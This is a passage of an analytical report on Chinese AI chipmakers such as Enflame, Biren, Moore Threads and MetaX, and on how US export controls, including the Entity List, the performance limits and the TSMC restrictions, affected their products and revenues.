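Enflame's main hope is the L600, a chip for both training and inference with 144 gigabytes of memory. The company says that it and its customers have used this generation to train several models in Alibaba's Qwen series and small and medium-sized versions of Tencent's Hunyuan, but it gave no training times or costs. It also didn't publish the L600's specifications in its comparison for the exchange. It listed speed, memory and power consumption for Nvidia's and AMD's chips, but wrote only that its own were at a leading level in China.

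Enflame launched the L600 in July 2025 and planned to begin mass production in the second half of 2026, with bulk deliveries in 2027. TMTPost reported that Enflame had not announced the start of mass production by 13 September 2026. In its own account in April, the company described the L600 as "about to" enter mass production in one passage and as already shipping in another. The early shipments may have been samples, since Enflame had sent a key customer a trial system of 64 linked cards.

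Enflame has already set aside 1.5 billion yuan from its listing for its fifth generation of chips, due in 2027, and 1.2 billion for the sixth, due in 2029. Another 3.3 billion will go to joint hardware and software projects, including clusters of more than 10,000 cards. If the L600 is late, Enflame will have little time to sell it before its successor arrives.

### Vastai's two kinds of chip

Vastai makes specialised inference cards and the SG100, a 7-nanometre GPU for graphics and AI in data centres. The combination suits businesses such as cloud gaming and online video, which need to draw images, compress video and run AI models on the results.

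It is hard to tell how well this works commercially. Vastai was still unlisted at the end of 2025, and unlisted companies in China need not publish their accounts. There is little public information about its sales, losses and main customers, so its choice of chips has not received the same scrutiny as Enflame's.

### Zhonghao Xinying's TPU

Zhonghao Xinying follows Google's approach most closely. It makes its Chana chip on a 12-nanometre process and claims the chip is 1.5 times as fast as Nvidia's A100. The company also offers a system, Taize, that links up to 1,024 of the chips.

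Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, using a more advanced 7-nanometre process than the Chana's. If the claim is right, Zhonghao Xinying's design has made up for an older manufacturing method, as advocates of specialised chips would expect. But the comparison is a poor guide to how the Chana would do against newer competitors. According to figures Enflame gave the exchange, the A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, and Nvidia's later H100 reaches 989 trillion. A chip 1.5 times as fast as the A100 on that measure would reach 468 trillion, less than half the H100's speed. And if the claim refers to a particular task, the result could be quite different on another, because a specialised chip does best on the work it was designed for.

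A buyer would also want to know the Chana's memory capacity, its power consumption when running a full model and how many are in daily use. Zhonghao Xinying promised a second-generation chip for 2026, but it is unclear whether customers can buy it yet.

Zhonghao Xinying has promised investors a listing, but it could also reach the stock market through Tianpu, a Shanghai-listed maker of rubber car parts. Yang Gongyifan and Zhonghao Xinying moved to take control of Tianpu in August 2025. Tianpu's shareholders would gain a stake in the chip business only if Zhonghao Xinying transferred that business to Tianpu.

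## Whether US export controls held these companies back or made their market

US export controls limit which foundries can make a Chinese designer's chips and which Nvidia chips its customers can buy instead. The six companies don't all face the same restrictions, and the rules have changed repeatedly since October 2022.

### The Entity List and footnote 4

The harshest measure, the Entity List, restricts companies by name. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added 13 Chinese firms to the list. Seven have Biren in their names and three are Moore Threads companies. The bureau said it listed the firms because they develop advanced computing chips, which can provide AI for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It didn't allege that Biren or Moore Threads had supplied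 the Chinese armed forces.

Anyone who wants to send a listed company something covered by US export rules needs a licence, and the bureau presumes that it will refuse. The rules normally cover American goods and foreign goods with enough controlled American content. All 13 firms also carry a mark called footnote 4, which extends the rules to other goods made abroad if they meet two conditions:

1. The item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product.
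2. A listed company is a party to the deal, or the seller knows that the item will go into something a listed company makes or orders.

All advanced foundries use American machines, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Biren meets both conditions, regardless of the chip's speed. The rule also covers chips that SMIC makes for Biren on American machines, but the US has little power to enforce it inside China.

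eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy* still showed Biren's Shanghai companies on the US Entity List, with footnote 4, on 13 July 2026. Moore Threads still cited its place on the list as a risk in its 2025 prospectus. Getting off the list is hard because the government committee in charge can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

The 2023 rule named none of the other four companies. Enflame's main company, Shanghai Enflame Technology, had no entry under that name in July 2026. The current status of MetaX, Vastai and Zhonghao Xinying is unconfirmed. Press references to "US sanctions" don't establish whether a company is listed, because the US also restricts chips by performance, regardless of who designs them.

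The Bureau of Industry and Security has written a rule that would automatically extend the list to cover companies majority-owned by listed ones, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the change until 10 January 2027.

### How the performance limit works

The US introduced performance limits in October 2022 and revised them a year later, partly to simplify the calculation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised rule gives each chip a score called total processing performance, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China.

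Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. At 8-bit precision the chip runs twice as fast, but each operation uses half as many bits, so the score is the same. The rule has a second test for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, because otherwise a designer could split one large chip into several small ones that each stayed below the limit.

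This scoring makes it risky for companies to boast about a chip's speed. Zhonghao Xinying claims that its Chana chip is 1.5 times as fast as the A100. If that holds on this measure, the Chana scores 7,488, and a foundry outside China would need a US licence to make it for the company.

### From TSMC to Chinese foundries

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing and one of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips. Later that month, a year before Biren's listing, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended production of Biren's advanced chips. The Financial Times then reported that Biren had changed the BR100's stated transfer rate from 640 gigabytes a second to 576, just below the limit.

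The change did not affect the chip's processing speed. Biren advertised more than 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of at least 16,000. When the bureau dropped the data-transfer condition in 2023, the BR100 was far over the limit, and the Entity List barred Biren from using TSMC in any case. The chips Biren has since brought to market are the BR106, BR110 and BR166. The BR100 was its flagship, and this is the clearest case of the controls damaging one of the six companies.

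MetaX and Enflame could still use TSMC if their chips were weak enough. Both sent it downgraded designs in late 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024), which cites a Reuters report based on four people familiar with the matter. The companies had earlier marketed their chips as comparable to Nvidia's. Reuters identified MetaX's weaker chip as the C280 and said the stronger C500 had sold out in China. Weaker chips kept the companies in business, but customers needed more of them, and more electricity and networking, to do the same work.

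That option largely closed in November 2024. Reuters reported that the US had ordered TSMC to stop shipping Chinese customers AI chips made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes, after researchers found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor. The following month the US also restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to most advanced AI chips.

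A general rule followed in January 2025, requiring foundries to presume that an advanced processor is over the performance limit unless the US has approved its designer or the foundry can show otherwise. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). MetaX and Enflame therefore have little prospect of returning to TSMC with their best designs, even if neither is on the Entity List.

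The companies have had to turn to Chinese foundries. MetaX says it built its C600 on a domestic supply chain, and mass production of the chip began 18 months after the order to TSMC. Some of that time would have gone into developing a new chip anyway. But SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern, so it has to expose the finest layers several times on older ones. This adds cost and tends to produce more faulty chips. SMIC also makes chips for Huawei, so the smaller companies compete with their largest Chinese rival for factory capacity.

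### What the founders and their companies have said

Zhang Jianzhong has spoken about the subject more than the other founders. In November 2023, three weeks after the US added Moore Threads to its Entity List, he told staff in a letter that there was no "darkest hour" for Chinese GPUs. The same letter announced job cuts. In December 2025, shortly after the company listed its shares, he said that developers need not wait for foreign products. But in September 2026 he admitted that Chinese GPUs still trail the world's best, so although developers may now have a Chinese chip to use, it does not match the best they might otherwise have bought.

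In a company statement, Biren said it strongly opposed the decision to list it and would appeal to the US government to reconsider. Zhang Wen did not make a similar personal statement.

Zhonghao Xinying has said that its chips need no foreign technology licences. That claim concerns the design, and the finished chips can still fall under US rules if the foundry that makes them uses American machines.

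No comparable public statement by Chen Weiliang, Zhao Lidong or Qian Jun is known. MetaX and Enflame didn't respond when Reuters asked about the downgraded designs. They had good reason to keep quiet, because publicity could have drawn Washington's attention to their remaining access to TSMC.

Companies disclose risks more candidly in filings than their founders do in speeches, because a company that hides a serious risk from investors can face legal trouble. MetaX, for example, warned that trade restrictions affecting its suppliers could seriously impair deliveries. But companies list almost anything that might go wrong, so such warnings are weak evidence of past harm. The accounts are better evidence. Moore Threads' advance payments to suppliers grew more than fiftyfold between the end of 2022 and September 2026. Much of that increase reflects the company's growth, but the payments also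 tie up cash that a designer with secure access to several foundries could use elsewhere.

### The argument that the controls created a market

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls drove Chinese customers to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 he called the policy a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang has a commercial interest in selling more chips there, but others made a similar point much earlier. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about disadvantaging American companies, but that its priority was national security.

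The timing partly supports Huang. Biren had almost no revenue in 2022, and the other companies were also small. Their sales grew rapidly after the controls tightened. But all six companies started before October 2022, and Tencent invested in Enflame in 2018. Chinese customers and investors already wanted an alternative to Nvidia. ChatGPT also appeared less than two months after the first rule on AI chips and sharply increased worldwide demand for computing power, so sales would probably have grown without the controls.

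Nvidia still shipped more AI cards in China than Huawei in the first half of 2026, according to IDC, and roughly seven to fourteen times as many as Moore Threads. The gap in computing power may be wider, because the count doesn't account for how powerful each card is. If the controls opened up a market, Huawei has taken far more of it than the start-ups have.

Nvidia's position also reflects a change in US policy. Since 15 January 2026 the US has reviewed licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must certify that the US has enough supply, that production for China won't take foundry capacity from American customers, and that the buyer has adequate security, according to the Federal Register notice (2026). Jeffrey Kessler,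 the under secretary in charge, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so it scores 15,824, more than three times the 2023 limit. A Chinese internet company may still be able to buy one under licence, while Biren would need a licence to have TSMC make even a much slower chip and would probably not get it. This is close to the worst combination for Biren and Moore Threads, because Nvidia, their strongest competitor, can return to China while they remain cut off from the best factories.

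A recent change to US rules also works in their favour. Chinese companies could previously rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without breaking those rules. From November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to a note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Some of the demand that went abroad may now shift to Chinese chips.

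Beijing has also pushed buyers towards domestic suppliers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. It is unclear how strictly that guidance applies at the end of 2026, and Nvidia's shipments show that China had not shut the company out altogether. Still, some of the sales that Huang attributes to American controls may be due as much to Chinese policy. The effects of the two policies are hard to separate, because the controls gave Beijing a strong reason to favour domestic chips.

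### Which effect was larger

Moore Threads and Biren, which were added to the Entity List in 2023, had combined revenue of about 775 million yuan in 2024, roughly half the 1.47 billion of MetaX and Enflame. In the first half of 2026, Moore Threads and Biren had 2.98 billion yuan, compared with 2.44 billion for the other two. By this rough comparison, the listing may have held the two companies back at first, but it did not stop them from catching up.

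Other explanations are possible. The order to TSMC in late 2024 affected MetaX and Enflame too, and Moore Threads and Biren had at least a year before that to look for other suppliers. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and Enflame's sales depend heavily on Tencent.

The controls probably increased demand for these companies' chips while making the chips worse, more expensive and harder to produce. Before 2024 the companies sold little, so the damage probably outweighed the benefit, most clearly for Biren. Since then the extra demand has probably mattered more for their revenue. Supply may now limit sales more than demand does. Enflame says Tencent wants far more chips than Enflame can deliver, and a company in that position gains little from more customers.

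Moore Threads has a large inventory. If it is mainly wafers and memory bought in case supplies run short, it is a cost of the controls. If it is mainly finished cards, demand is weaker than the company's growth suggests. A breakdown of the inventory would help to show whether the controls have held these companies back or made their market, as would figures for unfilled orders and for how many working chips each company gets from a Chinese wafer.

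The H200 licences could provide the best evidence. If private Chinese companies that can buy the H200 keep ordering from Moore Threads, MetaX or Biren, these chipmakers have customers who would stay without the controls. If the orders stop, Huang is right that the controls made the chipmakers' market.
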